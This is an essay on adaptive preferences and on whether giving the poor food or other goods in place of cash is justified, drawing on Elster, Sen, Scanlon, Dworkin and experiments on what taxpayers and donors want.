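In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster used the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour to explain adaptive preferences, which change to fit a person's options without the person noticing. He distinguished them from preferences that someone deliberately changes, as a Stoic might by training herself to want less, and from preferences that change through learning. A woman who moves to a city and comes to prefer it knows both city life and the life she left, and may still prefer the city if she has to leave. If her preference changes to match wherever she lives, it is probably adaptive.

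Amartya Sen worried that poor people who have learned to expect little may appear to be doing well. He often cited a 1944 survey near Calcutta, the year after the Bengal famine, in which 48.5% of widowers but only 2.5% of widows described their health as poor or indifferent. Widows were among the most deprived people in Bengal, so it is hard to believe that they were so much healthier. The survey does not show whether they had stopped noticing their illnesses or just didn't mention them to the interviewer. Either way, an agency that allocated clinics according to how people said they felt would have favoured the widowers over the widows.

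Martha Nussbaum describes women in a dry part of Andhra Pradesh who were malnourished and had no reliable clean water, but did not seem angry about it. After a government programme taught them about their rights and about conditions elsewhere, they began to demand clean water, electricity and visits from a health worker. Nussbaum takes this to show why a just society needs a list of capabilities that does not depend on what people currently ask for. But the women may have wanted clean water all along and seen no point in asking for it. They learned from the programme that somebody might listen, which would give them a reason to ask even if their wants had not changed.

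In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), the philosopher Serene Khader argues that outsiders often mistake a sensible bargain for a distorted desire. A woman who serves her husband and sons first and eats what is left may believe that she deserves less food. Or she may want the food badly but want even more to avoid a quarrel with the man who controls the money and could throw her out. In the second case she has chosen the best of some bad options, and lessons in self-esteem will not help her much. Khader criticises a deprived person's preference only if it is inconsistent with the person's basic flourishing, it formed under bad conditions, and the person would probably give it up under better ones.

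To tell resignation from bargaining, the agency can change the consequences of a choice for the woman without trying to change her mind. It might offer her a meal at the clinic, out of her husband's sight. If she eats it, she wanted food all along. If she refuses, she may think it wrong to eat more than her share, or she may distrust the clinic, so staff would have to ask why. They could also ask whether she would want her daughter to eat last. An answer of "No, but what can I do?" would suggest a bargain, while "Of course, she is a girl" would suggest something closer to what worried Sen.

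Neither answer shows that she is wrong. People adapt to good circumstances as well as bad ones, and a nun or a retired boxer may want less than she used to without having lost anything. Elster's test can show that a preference depends on a narrow set of options. To conclude that the preference is a poor guide to her welfare, we must also assume that a wider set would lead her to prefer what is good for her. That assumption is often plausible when the options involve food, safety or schooling.

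### Acland's rationality multiplier

If people in poverty misallocate some of their money, a dollar of aid may be worth less than a dollar to them. But if aid also helps them think more clearly, they may spend their other money better, which may make the dollar of aid worth more than a dollar. Acland's *rationality multiplier* combines the two effects in a single number.

Imagine a woman who has $15,000 a year and spends more than she should on ultra-processed food, which she enjoys now but which will harm her health later. With a *β* of 0.5, she counts only half of the future harm. Acland asks for the smallest budget that would leave her equally well off if she spent it rationally, by her own preferences with the bias removed. This is the expenditure function again, applied to corrected preferences. If *V*₀ is the value of her spending before a transfer of *T* and *V*₁ is the value afterwards,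 then her adjuster is

*a* = (*V*₁ − *V*₀) / *T*.

The multiplier is her adjuster minus the adjuster of the taxpayer who pays for the transfer. Acland considers a transfer of $8,100, roughly what a single American could get in a year from food stamps and cash welfare. In the more hopeful case, *β* rises with income until it reaches the taxpayer's 0.8 at $25,000. The dollar values in the first three rows below follow from Acland's adjusters.

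| | Her bias stays the same | Her bias shrinks as income rises |
|---|---|---|
| Value to her of $15,000 before the transfer | $13,455 | $13,455 |
| Value to her of $23,100 after it | $20,721 | $22,673 |
| Her gain from the $8,100 | $7,266 | $9,218 |
| Her adjuster | 0.897 | 1.138 |
| Taxpayer's adjuster | 0.990 | 0.990 |
| Multiplier | −0.093 | 0.148 |
| Net effect on society | −$753 | about +$1,200 |

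In the second column she gains more than the $8,100 she receives because she also makes better use of the $15,000 she already had. These figures don't account for a dollar usually mattering more to a poor person than to a rich one. They also leave out the economic cost of raising the tax, which Acland puts at $2,146. Including that cost would turn the $1,200 gain into a $946 loss.

Whether the multiplier is positive depends on whether money makes people more rational, and by how much. Acland finds the research on scarcity the most persuasive evidence that it does. Indian sugarcane farmers, for example, did worse on tests of cognitive capacity and self-control before the harvest, when they were short of money, than after it. But scarcity can also improve decisions. Poor people typically don't make the mistake, common among well-off people, of going to more trouble to save a fixed sum on a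 cheap item than to save the same sum on an expensive one.

Alem and Loeser tested the link with cash more directly by giving large transfers to randomly chosen people and then having them choose between earlier and later payments. Those who got the cash chose more patiently. That fits Acland's model, but it would also happen if people had been impatient only because they were short of money. In that case they had not been misallocating anything, and the model would be wrong to count the change as the correction of a mistake. But Alem and Loeser found that shortage of money could not fully explain the choices, because people passed up equivalent opportunities to save. Acland calls the evidence strong enough to justify a preliminary investigation and advises analysts to proceed with caution.

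The multiplier gives little support to the official with the parcel, even though it is based on the idea that poor people spend badly. The healthy food would be inframarginal for the recipient, so she could buy as much processed food as she would have with cash. In Acland's example, goods would do better than cash only under extreme conditions, such as a transfer of more than $213,000 or a *β* of about 0.01.

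### Which preferences are the true ones?

Acland has to assume that the woman's true preferences are those she would have with a *β* of 1, because her actual choices don't reveal them. In their book *Escaping Paternalism*, the economists Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman object to this step. When someone wants to save on Monday and to spend on Friday, an analyst who calls Monday's preference the true one has taken sides. Rizzo and Whitman think such analysts lend "the veneer of science" to an old moral preference for patience and moderation. Even if everyone agreed that the patient preference was the right one, the analyst would still need to know how strong this woman's bias was and whether laboratory findings applied to her shopping.

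Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel try to avoid taking sides. On their approach, as Acland describes it, an analyst can call something an improvement only if the person would choose it under all the relevant conditions, including both Monday's and Friday's. As a result, the analyst often cannot say anything. Acland finds it hard to accept that an analyst using this approach could not even say that a woman was better off for having become less present-biased.

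The economist Bryan Caplan opposes most paternalist policy, but in his Econlib review of the book he answers the problem differently. He agrees that researchers who talk about true preferences often rely on a view of what is good for people, but he thinks they are right to have one and should admit it. In his view, an alcoholic who ruins his life is acting on his own preferences, and those preferences are bad for him. Explaining what has gone wrong does not require a second, sober set of preferences. Caplan adds that believing in objective welfare does not commit anyone to forcing it on people.

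Rizzo and Whitman answered with the case of a severely obese man who concludes that, all things considered, his life is the one for him. They accept that some choices would objectively maximise his health or lifespan. But they think he should decide how to weigh those against pleasure and spontaneity, and that he needs help only if his behaviour makes him worse off from his own perspective. In *Escaping Paternalism Book Club*, Caplan asks whether they would say the same of a bright child who has heard all the warnings and still wants to play with a loaded gun. He also suggests that "better off" might mean happier in the long run.

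The child with the gun is a good counterexample to the claim that wanting something always makes it good for you. He is a weaker one against Rizzo and Whitman's actual view, because he will probably be glad in a few years that someone took the gun away, so his want fails by his own later standards. The obese man would be a better test, because he could accept every forecast about his mood and still say that he cares more about food than about being happy. Caplan is willing to describe such people that way. So Caplan and his opponents could agree on every fact about the man and disagree only about whether knowingly giving up happiness for food makes him worse off.

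More practically, Caplan says that Rizzo and Whitman's broad idea of "inclusive rationality" is close to unfalsifiable, and notes that they give no definite example of an irrational choice. An agency needs to recognise mistakes, and it can use the standard they offer for the obese man, which is whether his behaviour makes him worse off from his own perspective. The mother who asks the agency to hold her to her earlier choice has met that standard, but an official who merely thinks she watches too much television has not shown that she meets it.

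### A strong want and a weak claim

A want may be sound and still not oblige anyone to help satisfy it. The best-known example comes from the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who described a man willing to give up a decent diet to build a monument to his god. Scanlon thought this willingness did not make the man's claim to help with the monument as strong as his claim to help in getting enough to eat.

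Suppose $50 a month would buy a man either enough food or stone for something he wants to build, and he would choose the stone. Judged by his preferences, the stone benefits him at least as much as the food. If stronger preferences made for stronger claims, strangers who ought to help him eat would have at least as much reason to help him build. Hardly anyone believes this, so the strength of a claim must depend on something else, which Scanlon (1975), in *Preference and urgency*, calls the *urgency* of an interest. He calls a standard for comparing claims subjective if it rests only on the preferences of the people concerned, and objective otherwise. He concludes that we seem to use objective standards.

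The argument does not require the man to be ignorant, weak-willed or resigned. The monument may matter more to him than anything else in his life. Thomas Nagel similarly argues that anyone has a reason to want your bad headache to stop, but that if you long to climb Kilimanjaro, other people have little reason to care whether you reach the top, even if you would put up with many headaches to get there.

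More than twenty years later, in *The Status of Well-Being*, Scanlon (1996) offered an explanation of why what people want can differ from what they have a claim to. People value many things for reasons unrelated to their own benefit. Someone who campaigns to save Venice wants the city to survive because it is worth saving, and it would be odd for a rich friend to save it as a favour to her. The measures we use in moral argument are also narrower than the ones we use to judge our own lives. Rawls proposed comparing people's shares of goods such as income, liberties and the social bases of self-respect, and Sen proposed comparing their capabilities. Two people could score the same on either measure even if one was much happier and more successful. Scanlon thinks this is right, because these measures cover only the parts of a life that social institutions have a responsibility to provide for.

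The same want can therefore create different claims on different people. Scanlon imagines having good reason to become an artist or a labour organiser, though it would make his own life go worse, and thinks his friends and family might have reason to help him anyway. The man's fellow worshippers may likewise owe him some help with the monument even if a food agency does not.

The argument is about how much others owe the man, but people easily stretch it into an argument about what he may do with the money. If he qualifies for $50 a month because he is underfed, a supporter of cash can say that his hunger justifies the payment and how he spends it is his own business. But he may spend the $50 on stone and come back hungry. His hunger is just as urgent the second time, so urgency alone gives no reason to turn him away. To refuse him, the agency would need a view about who should pay for the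 consequences of a person's choices.

### Expensive tastes

In a 1981 article on equality of welfare, Ronald Dworkin imagined a society that has distributed money so that everyone is equally satisfied. A man named Louis decides to cultivate a refined taste, such as one for plovers' eggs and rare claret. Once he has acquired it, his income leaves him less satisfied than everyone else. To restore equality, the society would have to take money from people with plain tastes and give it to Louis. Dworkin thought this would be unfair, because Louis is entitled to spend all of his fair share of resources on claret but not to enlarge that share at other people's expense by changing what he likes.

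A standard of equal satisfaction also gives too little to people who have learned to want very little. Sen's widows, who reported hardly any ill health, would get less than the widowers, and Louis would get more than his neighbours. An agency that distributes money according to need, measured by income or nutrition, avoids both results. If a family comes to want a $60 television subscription instead of a $30 one, its payment stays the same.

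Louis chose his taste, but most people do not choose theirs. G. A. Cohen imagined two men, Paul, who loves photography, and Fred, who loves fishing. Fishing is cheap, but Paul cannot afford his hobby. If Paul never chose to love photography and cannot stop, it seems to be bad luck that his pleasures cost more, and Cohen thought egalitarians should compensate people for bad luck. Dworkin replied that compensation should depend on whether Paul identifies with the taste, not on whether he chose it. A craving he wished to be rid of would be more like a disability and might call for compensation. But Paul is glad to love photography, so it would be strange for him to call it a misfortune.

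Food aid raises a harder case than Louis's claret or Paul's camera. A child with coeliac disease needs special bread, and almost everyone would pay the extra cost. A devout family needs halal or kosher meat, which may also cost more. The family did not choose its religion as Louis chose claret, but it identifies with that religion completely. On Dworkin's view, the family should apparently pay the difference out of its fair share, as Paul should pay for his film. Many people who accept this for Paul would reject it for the family, which suggests that they are also relying on some idea of which interests are urgent.

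### Is urgency only the evaluator's taste?

An obvious reply to Scanlon is that he has merely ranked the man's wants by his own wants. A secular professor thinks food is important and monuments are not, and describes this difference as one of urgency. In a town where everyone believes the harvest depends on the god, building the monument might seem as urgent as repairing a dam.

Part of that difference is factual, because the townspeople expect the monument to prevent famine and so they too treat hunger as urgent. To find out whether they would rank a monument for its own sake above food, we would have to ask them about a god who wants to be honoured but does nothing for the crops.

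Scanlon conceded that the reasons for using an objective standard seem "inconclusive and possibly circular". The man prefers the monument to food, so we have to overrule his preferences to say that food is more urgent because it contributes more to his welfare. If our only ground for overruling them is that we recognise stronger claims to food, the argument is circular.

To resolve this, he suggested that a standard of urgency can be something people construct because they disagree about what matters and still have to justify their demands to each other. It need not describe a natural fact about welfare. Each person looks for a standard that the others could accept too. The man with the monument has a reason to accept one that puts food first, because he also needs to eat, and a rule that funded whatever people wanted most would make him pay for monuments to other people's gods. An atheist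 can accept the same standard without sharing his beliefs.

This answers the charge that urgency is one evaluator's private taste, but it makes the standard depend on who has to agree. If nine-tenths of a town follow one religion, they may agree that its temple is urgent, and the other tenth will be paying for it. Scanlon's idea requires a standard that the minority could also accept, which is more demanding than a majority vote. People who have learned to expect little may also agree too easily to a standard that gives them little. Even full agreement on a list of urgent interests would not settle how to weigh them, so people who put both nutrition and shelter on the list could still disagree about whether the household's parcel matters more than its rent.

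Dworkin's argument is less open to the charge that it merely reflects the critic's own taste, because it does not require a low opinion of claret. Even if Louis is right that claret is the best thing in life, he is still asking others to pay more than their share. But Dworkin needs an account of what a fair share is, and of whether a special diet is a need or a taste. Someone who believes justice means making people equally satisfied would regard Louis's extra payment as part of his fair share.

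### What more evidence could settle

Each of these disputes has a part that somebody could investigate, and a part that would probably survive the investigation:

| Dispute | Useful evidence | What could remain in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Do buyers of leaded paint know what they are doing? | Where they use it, how much lead is in their children's blood, and what they buy after seeing the results | How much risk to a child cheaper housing is worth |
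| Does cash help poor people make better decisions? | Random transfers, followed by tasks with a known aim, such as finding the cheapest loan | Whether the patient preference is the true one |
| Is the woman who eats last resigned or bargaining? | Whether she eats when nobody at home will know | Whether a person who is content with little is badly off |
| Is the obese man worse off? | His health, his mood and whether he regrets his choices | Whether he is wrong to care more about food than about happiness |
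| Is food more urgent than a monument? | Whether people of different faiths rank claims the same way | Whether the agreement should bind someone who rejects it |

Surveys have a different role in the last row than in the two above it. In *A glimpse of Thomas M. Scanlon Jr.'s courses on issues in ethics*, Scanlon tells students that nobody has the authority to settle what makes a life better, and that a poll cannot settle it either. The obese man could be right about his own life even if every neighbour thought he was wasting it. But on Scanlon's account of urgency, whether a standard is suitable for judging claims depends partly on what people are willing to accept from each other. If an agency surveyed believers and atheists and found that both put children's meals ahead of any monument, it would learn something about what the man can reasonably ask of them, but not about how much the monument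 is worth to him.

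## Finding out what taxpayers and donors want, and whether they have the facts right

Taxpayers who object to paying for what other people want also have preferences of their own, including about what recipient households eat. In *Why Is So Much Redistribution In-Kind and Not in Cash?*, Liscow and Pershing (2022) asked Americans to compare cash with a transfer that could buy only a bundle of necessities. The public overwhelmingly preferred the necessities, largely for paternalistic reasons. When registering the experiment, Liscow (2020) wrote that majorities of almost every group had this preference but that a sample of intellectual elites did not. Officials who rely on their colleagues' views to gauge public opinion may therefore misjudge it.

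A taxpayer may prefer to give food because she thinks it will do the household more good, or because she wrongly believes the household would rather have it. She may also dislike the idea of people on welfare choosing for themselves, whatever they would choose. Better information about recipients would probably change her belief about what the household wants, but might not change her dislike of letting recipients choose.

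### Food baskets or gift cards

To separate these reasons, Ambuehl, Bernheim and colleagues (2025), in *Interventionist Preferences and the Welfare State*, recruited 1,997 Americans to make decisions for people on food stamps. Each participant saw a blurred photograph and a short description of one recipient. Every month for six months, he would get either a basket of groceries costing $55 to $75 or gift cards for a wide range of shops. The cards could buy alcohol, cigarettes and lottery tickets at petrol stations, but no groceries except a few items sold there. Participants knew that only one recipient in 20 was real, and that if theirs was, the researchers would carry out one of their decisions, picked at random.

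Participants made two kinds of decision, each at eight card values from $0 to $130. In an *intervention decision*, the participant either imposed the food or let the recipient choose between the food and the cards. In a *surrogate decision*, she had to pick the food or the cards for him. Her enforcement price is the card value at which she stopped imposing the food, and her surrogate price is the value at which she started picking the cards for him.

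Suppose a participant trusts the recipient's judgement but doesn't know his tastes. She thinks the basket is equally likely to be worth $50, $70 or $90 to him, and the cards are worth $65:

| Value of the basket to him | What he gets if she imposes food | What he gets if he chooses |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | $50 | $65, in cards |
| $70 | $70 | $70 |
| $90 | $90 | $90 |
| Average | $70 | $75 |

If the participant has to pick for the recipient, she should pick the food, since $70 is more than $65. But she should let him choose if she can, because he will take the cards in the one case where they are better for him. So a participant who cares only about the recipient's welfare, and mostly trusts his judgement, should have an enforcement price well below her surrogate price. If the two prices are equal, either she doubts his judgement or she cares about something other than his welfare.

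About 80% of participants imposed food when the cards were worth something but not much. Another 12% did so only when the cards were worthless, and 8% never did. Even when the cards were worth $130, about twice the cost of the basket, 13% imposed food. About half had an enforcement price below their surrogate price, and for just over 40% the two were equal.

Spite does not explain this, since 90% of participants gave their recipient more than half when they split $50 between him and a random taxpayer. They also took his preferences into account. Those who learned that he valued the basket at more than $70 raised their surrogate price by $19 on average, and those who learned that he valued it at less lowered theirs by $14.

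Participants also cared less about his diet than one might expect. Some were deciding about a basket that followed the American Heart Association's guidelines, and others about one that matched what people on food stamps typically eat. They expected only the first basket to make his diet healthier, yet average enforcement prices differed by just 79 cents, which could easily be chance. Information about alcohol made more difference. Some participants read that drinking was common among recipients and that petrol station cards could buy alcohol, while others read that recipients spend half as much on alcohol as the typical American adult. Both groups read true information, but enforcement prices were $6 higher in the first.

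### What payers get wrong

The researchers asked 270 people on food stamps to choose between the basket and different amounts in cards. The basket was worth $48.10 to them on average. Participants had guessed $74.75, which was more than 50% too high.

Because participants took recipients' wishes seriously, this mistake led them to restrict more than they intended. When the cards were worth $60, they thought their decisions would force food on 13% of recipients who wanted the cards, but the real figure was 32.5%. Ambuehl and colleagues suggest that people with higher incomes are used to paying more for groceries and assume that others value them as highly. Participants may also have pictured an average recipient who liked everything in the basket, although real recipients dislike some of it. The $48.10 is not quite a cash value, because cash would also have bought groceries, but participants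 were guessing about the same cards.

Fears that recipients will spend cash on alcohol and drugs have more basis than many supporters of cash admit. In *Paternalistic Social Assistance*, Chorniy, Finkelstein and Notowidigdo (2025) used two decades of records from South Carolina to study the days after benefits arrived. Emergency visits for drug and alcohol use rose by 20–30% after payments of Supplemental Security Income, a federal cash benefit, but did not rise after food stamps arrived. This rise doesn't show how much cash adds to drinking over the whole month, or how many recipients are involved. Still, it is evidence that the form of a transfer can affect what some people do with it, and a taxpayer who worries about this is not simply prejudiced.

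### How much of the disagreement is factual?

Ambuehl and colleagues built a model to estimate how much each motive contributed. If the basket is worth *r* to the recipient, the payer thinks it ought to be worth

*v* = *α* + *βr*.

A payer who deferred to him completely would have an *α* of 0 and a *β* of 1. The estimates were $10.61 and 0.85, so if the basket is worth $100 to him, she thinks it ought to be worth about $96. Differences between *v* and *r* give her a *welfarist* motive to intervene, meaning one that rests only on how well his life goes. She also gets a satisfaction worth *A* from restricting him, or a discomfort if *A* is negative. Apart from some random variation, she lets him choose between the food and cards worth *p* if

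E[(*p* − *v*) × 1(*r* < *p*)] > *A*.

The left-hand side is what she expects him to gain from having the choice. It counts only the cases where he would take the cards, because otherwise he gets food either way. The estimate of *A* was $6.79. In the example above, the recipient would gain $5 on average from having the choice, so a payer with an *A* of $6.79 would impose the food. The model also includes people who insist on food as a matter of principle, whatever the cards are worth, and they made up an estimated 14.6% of participants.

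The researchers then changed one part of the model at a time and recalculated how many payers would remove the choice when the cards were worth $65, the middle of the range of basket costs:

| Change to the model | Payers who remove the choice | Reduction, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.1% | – |
| They know what the basket is worth to recipients | 29.2% | 22.9 |
| They have no desire for control | 28.7% | 23.4 |
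| They accept recipients' own valuations | 44.8% | 7.3 |
| Nobody insists on food on principle | 43.9% | 8.2 |

The reductions add up to 61.8 points, more than the 52.1% to be explained. They overlap because a payer may need two reasons to intervene. The payer in the example would stop imposing food if she lost her taste for control. She would also stop if she kept it but learned that the basket was worth $25, $45 or $75, since choosing would then gain the recipient $20 on average. She is therefore counted in both reductions. A payer who would stop only if both things changed would be counted in neither.

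If the model is right, correcting this one belief would therefore remove about 44% of the restrictions, a large share for a dispute that people often describe as one about values. The remaining 29.2% can't be attributed entirely to values either. Half of it comes from people who insist on food on principle, and their estimated share was 16.9% among participants told that drinking was common, but 11.5% among the others. This suggests that some of these principles depend on factual beliefs and so are not basic in Sen's sense.

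The desire for control may also depend partly on beliefs. Ambuehl and colleagues cannot tell whether participants enjoyed being in charge, thought people on welfare did not deserve a choice, or were following a social norm. Someone who thinks recipients are undeserving may believe they could easily find work, which is a claim about the labour market.

The estimate of *A* also depends on participants having understood why a choice is valuable. A participant who filled in both lists the same way, without thinking about the recipient who might dislike the basket, would appear to value control. The researchers checked that participants understood what their intervention decisions would do, and *A* stayed positive when the researchers assumed that participants were much surer of recipients' tastes than they said they were. *A* was also higher, as expected, among people who wanted tighter restrictions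 on food stamps ($7.93) than among those who wanted looser ones ($5.52). So *A* probably reflects some real desire for control, though I would not put much weight on the exact figure.

### When people hear the facts

The 29.2% comes from a simulation in which every payer learns and believes the truth, which real people may not do. Hickman (2023), in *Paternalism, Giving, and Incorrect Beliefs*, planned an experiment in which 600 poor households in rural Kenya would choose between two vouchers for somebody else. One could be spent on anything in local shops, and the other on anything except alcohol and cigarettes. Half the households would first learn how many earlier recipients had bought alcohol or cigarettes.

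Hickman (2024), in *Essays in Applied Microeconomics*, reports that most participants restricted strangers' vouchers even though this was costly, but were only half as likely to restrict their own. Recipients spent much less on alcohol and cigarettes than participants had predicted. According to Ambuehl and colleagues, correcting these beliefs made no substantial difference to people's willingness to restrict others. This may mean that facts will not settle the matter, and it fits the finding that economists' policy views follow their values more closely than their estimates. But Hickman also found that the information shifted beliefs only a little, and if participants did not believe the figures, the experiment cannot show what they would have done if they had. The participants were also poor people judging their neighbours rather than taxpayers, and the beliefs were about spending on alcohol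 and cigarettes, not about how much recipients wanted food.

Payers do respond to what recipients know. In *Knowledge and Freedom* (Grossmann, 2024), participants could either let a stranger choose between €15 for certain and an 80% chance of €20, or impose one of the options. They intervened over 60% less often when the stranger knew the exact odds. About 80% of participants told the stranger the odds if given the opportunity, but those who intervened were 30 percentage points less likely to do so than those who did not.

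In another part of the experiment, participants learned what an uninformed stranger would have chosen had he known the odds. Some used this to give him what he wanted, but participants' own preferences influenced what they imposed about as much as his did. When participant and stranger both preferred the €15, the participant imposed it 80% of the time, but when both preferred the gamble, she imposed it only 52% of the time. Some people evidently thought a safe option was right for a stranger even when neither of them would have chosen it. Food may similarly appeal to donors because no one can blame them for giving it.

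### Rules for other people

Hickman's participants were more willing to restrict their neighbours than themselves. The psychologist Juliana Schroeder describes a similar pattern in *The Paradox of Helping*, a Behavioral Scientist article that draws on her research with Adam Waytz and Nicholas Epley. They asked almost 300 employees to choose the more effective of two versions of each of six workplace policies, such as a strict or a suggested dress code. The employees picked the stricter version 28% of the time for themselves, 38% for an average employee in another division, and 65% for a schoolchild.

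A large group of employees can't all be more sensible than average, so some of the gap between 28% and 38% probably reflects a mistake, even though any one of them may well be right that she needs fewer rules than her colleagues. Schroeder attributes the mistake to a general tendency to think other people less rational and self-controlled than ourselves. In a related experiment, more than 500 donors read about aid recipients in Kenya and Uganda. Those who read that some were "smart and ambitious" were more likely to choose a charity that gives cash than those who read that some were "illiterate and resigned". The two groups gave about the same amount in total.

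The form of aid can also create the beliefs that donors use to justify it. Schroeder and her colleagues had 200 people read about identical refugee families. Half read that the United Nations refugee agency gave the families cash, and half read that it bought them food and shelter. Those who read about cash thought the refugees had more self-control. A charity that has sent parcels for years may therefore have taught its donors that recipients can't be trusted with money, so it should not treat the donors' opinion as independent support for parcels.

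Many of the Indian and Ethiopian households in the surveys described earlier preferred food, so Schroeder's further conclusion that recipients prefer aid that lets them choose is too simple. A donor who wants to give food may agree with the recipients, and the agency has to ask both what they want.

### Paying for choices that nobody will use

Some payers instead want to give people a choice for its own sake. Caspi, Gilman and Rafkin (2024), in *Preferences for Rights*, had 1,800 Americans allocate goods to poor people in Memphis, Tennessee. The goods included health care and a lawyer, which people often call rights, and ordinary goods such as bus tickets. In one experiment, participants could pay to let a recipient choose between a good and cash, instead of just giving him the cash. Among those at least 90% sure that he would take the cash, 55% paid to add the lawyer or health care to his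 options, and 39% paid to add an ordinary good.

In another experiment, a lottery had given the good to one of two equally needy people, neither of whom knew the result. Participants could pay to stop the researchers from drawing again. A new draw would be just as likely to help somebody, so anyone who cared only about the recipients' welfare should have paid nothing. But 53% paid when the prize was health care or a lawyer, and 46% paid when it was an ordinary good. Of those deciding about health care or lawyers, 73% paid in at least one of the two experiments.

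Some of these people may have misunderstood the task, or clicked on a positive amount because it seemed generous. Such errors should affect both kinds of good, so Caspi and colleagues rely mainly on the difference between the two. The case for special feelings about rights is therefore fairly strong, but it is less clear how many people had motives unrelated to welfare.

These participants paid to add a choice, while those in the food-basket experiment gave up some of the recipient's welfare to remove one. Ambuehl and colleagues point out that nobody in Memphis had the power to impose the lawyer, and that Americans may feel differently about tenants facing eviction than about people on food stamps. Either way, an agency can't assume that payers who care about something besides welfare will want recipients to have less freedom.

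### Do payers' wishes count as a benefit?

So far, the taxpayers' wishes have been something to understand. Some economists also count them as benefits. Finkelstein reproduces an argument from a review by Janet Currie and Firouz Gahvari, who write a rich person's satisfaction as

*u*(*x*, *g*; *g*ₚ),

where *x* and *g* are the other goods and the food that she consumes herself, and *g*ₚ is the food that a poor person eats. If *g*ₚ matters to her, the best in-kind transfer is better than cash.

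Compared with $150 in cash, for example, the $150 parcel makes the household eat $50 more food but leaves it $20 worse off. Suppose each of 1,000 taxpayers would pay 3 cents for the household to eat the extra food, or $30 in total. If the agency added $20 in cash to the parcel, the household would be as satisfied as with $150 in cash. The taxpayers would be better off, because they would pay $20 more for something worth $30 to them.

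The argument works only if the parcel changes what the household eats. If the household would have spent $220 on food anyway, the taxpayers get only a false impression for their 3 cents. The argument also assumes that payers want poor people to eat more, and the food-basket experiment gives some reason to doubt that. Someone who wanted this should have favoured food as much when choosing for the recipient as when deciding whether to let him choose, and should have cared whether the basket was healthy. Many participants seem to have wanted the restriction itself, and whether satisfying that wish counts as a benefit is a separate question.

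The same kind of reasoning can justify redistribution itself. Imagine that each of 1,000 taxpayers would give 1 cent for an extra dollar to reach a poor family. None would donate a dollar, because each would give up 100 cents for 1 cent's worth of satisfaction. But if a tax took a dollar from each of them, $1,000 would reach the poor, which would be worth $10 to each taxpayer. They could all vote for the tax without hypocrisy, even if none of them gave to charity. Economists call poverty relief a *public good* for people who care about the poor, because they all benefit from it no matter who pays. The tax leaves taxpayers who don't care about the poor worse off.

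This argument supports taxes better than it supports food parcels. Milton Friedman accepted a version of it in 1962 and wanted governments to help the poor with cash. Cash provides more of the public good if taxpayers want families to be better off in their own judgement, and food provides more only if taxpayers want families to eat.

### Wants about other people's lives

Ronald Dworkin objected to counting wants of this kind at all. He distinguished a person's *personal* preferences, about her own goods and opportunities, from her *external* preferences, about what other people should have. Suppose a city must choose between a swimming pool and a theatre, and many people who never swim favour the pool because they admire athletes. If the city counts their wishes, each swimmer's interest counts once for himself and again for every admirer. Dworkin called this double counting, and thought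 it denied people equal concern. If donors' wishes counted in the same way, a family they found appealing would have a stronger claim to food than an equally hungry family they found less appealing.

The economist John Harsanyi reached a similar view in stages. He first argued that malice, envy and sadism should not count in a morality based on goodwill towards others. Later he excluded all external preferences, including kind ones.

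The food-basket experiment gives a practical reason to take the objection seriously. Average enforcement prices were about $4 higher for black recipients than for white ones. The difference was only marginally significant, and conservative participants accounted for all of it. In the model, conservatives' satisfaction from restricting a recipient was worth $11.74 if he was black and $7.81 if he was white. An agency that counted this satisfaction as a benefit would find that restricting black families did more good than restricting white ones.

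Excluding every want about other people also creates problems. When the parents choose between the parcel and cash, their choice partly reflects their wishes for their children, so the household's own $130 includes external preferences. An agency that excluded those would have to count the children's welfare directly, which it should probably do anyway. Some wants are also hard to classify, such as a taxpayer's wish that the neighbours' children be fed so that they don't disrupt her daughter's class.

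Caspi and colleagues disagree with Dworkin, arguing that if people get satisfaction from upholding rights, even an economist who judges policies only by their effects on people's satisfaction has to count it. That follows if welfare consists in satisfying every preference, but few of the theories in the section on standards of benefit go that far. On most of them, we would need a further argument to show that a stranger's life goes better because the household got a parcel. Ambuehl and colleagues argue for attending to payers on the different ground that democratic policy should reflect what citizens want. That is a claim about who should decide, and it doesn't require counting taxpayers' satisfaction as a benefit.

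### What payers will fund

What taxpayers and donors want affects the household even if satisfying them isn't counted as a benefit. *Redistribution For Realists* (Liscow, 2022) argues that Americans resist redistribution through taxes but often support it through necessities such as food, housing and transport. Liscow and Pershing's respondents said they would redistribute considerably more in kind than in cash. Suppose taxpayers would fund the $150 parcel but only $100 in cash. The parcel is worth $130 to the household, so the household should prefer it, and an agency that insisted on cash out of respect for the household's wishes would leave it worse off.

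The forecast that the public will never pay for cash therefore matters, and agencies often make it without checking. An agency could test it by telling a random half of its donors what the parcel is worth to the families who get it, then comparing how much each half gives to a parcel fund and a cash fund. It should expect some shift towards cash, but perhaps not enough to reverse an overall preference for parcels. In Liscow and Pershing's survey, explaining why choice is valuable made people significantly more favourable to cash, yet most still preferred aid in kind.

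The agency could also use Sen's test by asking donors whether they would still want to send food if the family would eat the same either way. Figures on food spending may change the minds of donors who say no, but probably not of those who say yes.

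## Deciding when overriding recipients' wishes is justified

Suppose the donors will pay for either form of aid. The parents still want $150 in cash, and the official still wants to give them the parcel for their own good. Critics call this paternalism. The charge is puzzling because the household can refuse the parcel and keep its own $600.

### Is the parcel paternalistic?

Many readers treat John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* as the classic attack on paternalism. Hausman (2018), in *Efficacious and Ethical Public Paternalism*, argues that Mill objected more narrowly to limiting people's freedom against their will in order to benefit them. Leaving a parcel on a doorstep does not limit anyone's freedom in this way.

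Mill allowed exceptions, such as holding back a man who is about to step onto an unsafe bridge when there is no time to warn him. The philosopher Richard Arneson explains this by saying that the passer-by doesn't know the interference is against the man's will. The parcel also seems harmless by that test, because the household would rather have it than nothing, even though it would prefer cash.

The most prominent definition of paternalism comes from Gerald Dworkin. He thinks we act paternalistically when we interfere with someone's liberty or autonomy, without her consent, only because we believe it will be good for her. MacKay (2019), in *Basic Income, Cash Transfers, and Welfare State Paternalism*, points out that aid rarely fits this definition, because it gives people things without restricting them. A supporter of cash might reply that the household is entitled to money, so giving it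 something else limits its liberty. Someone who owes a friend $50 and repays her with a bookshop gift card has arguably limited the friend's liberty in the same way. But this reply assumes that poor people are entitled to cash, which is part of what the two sides disagree about.

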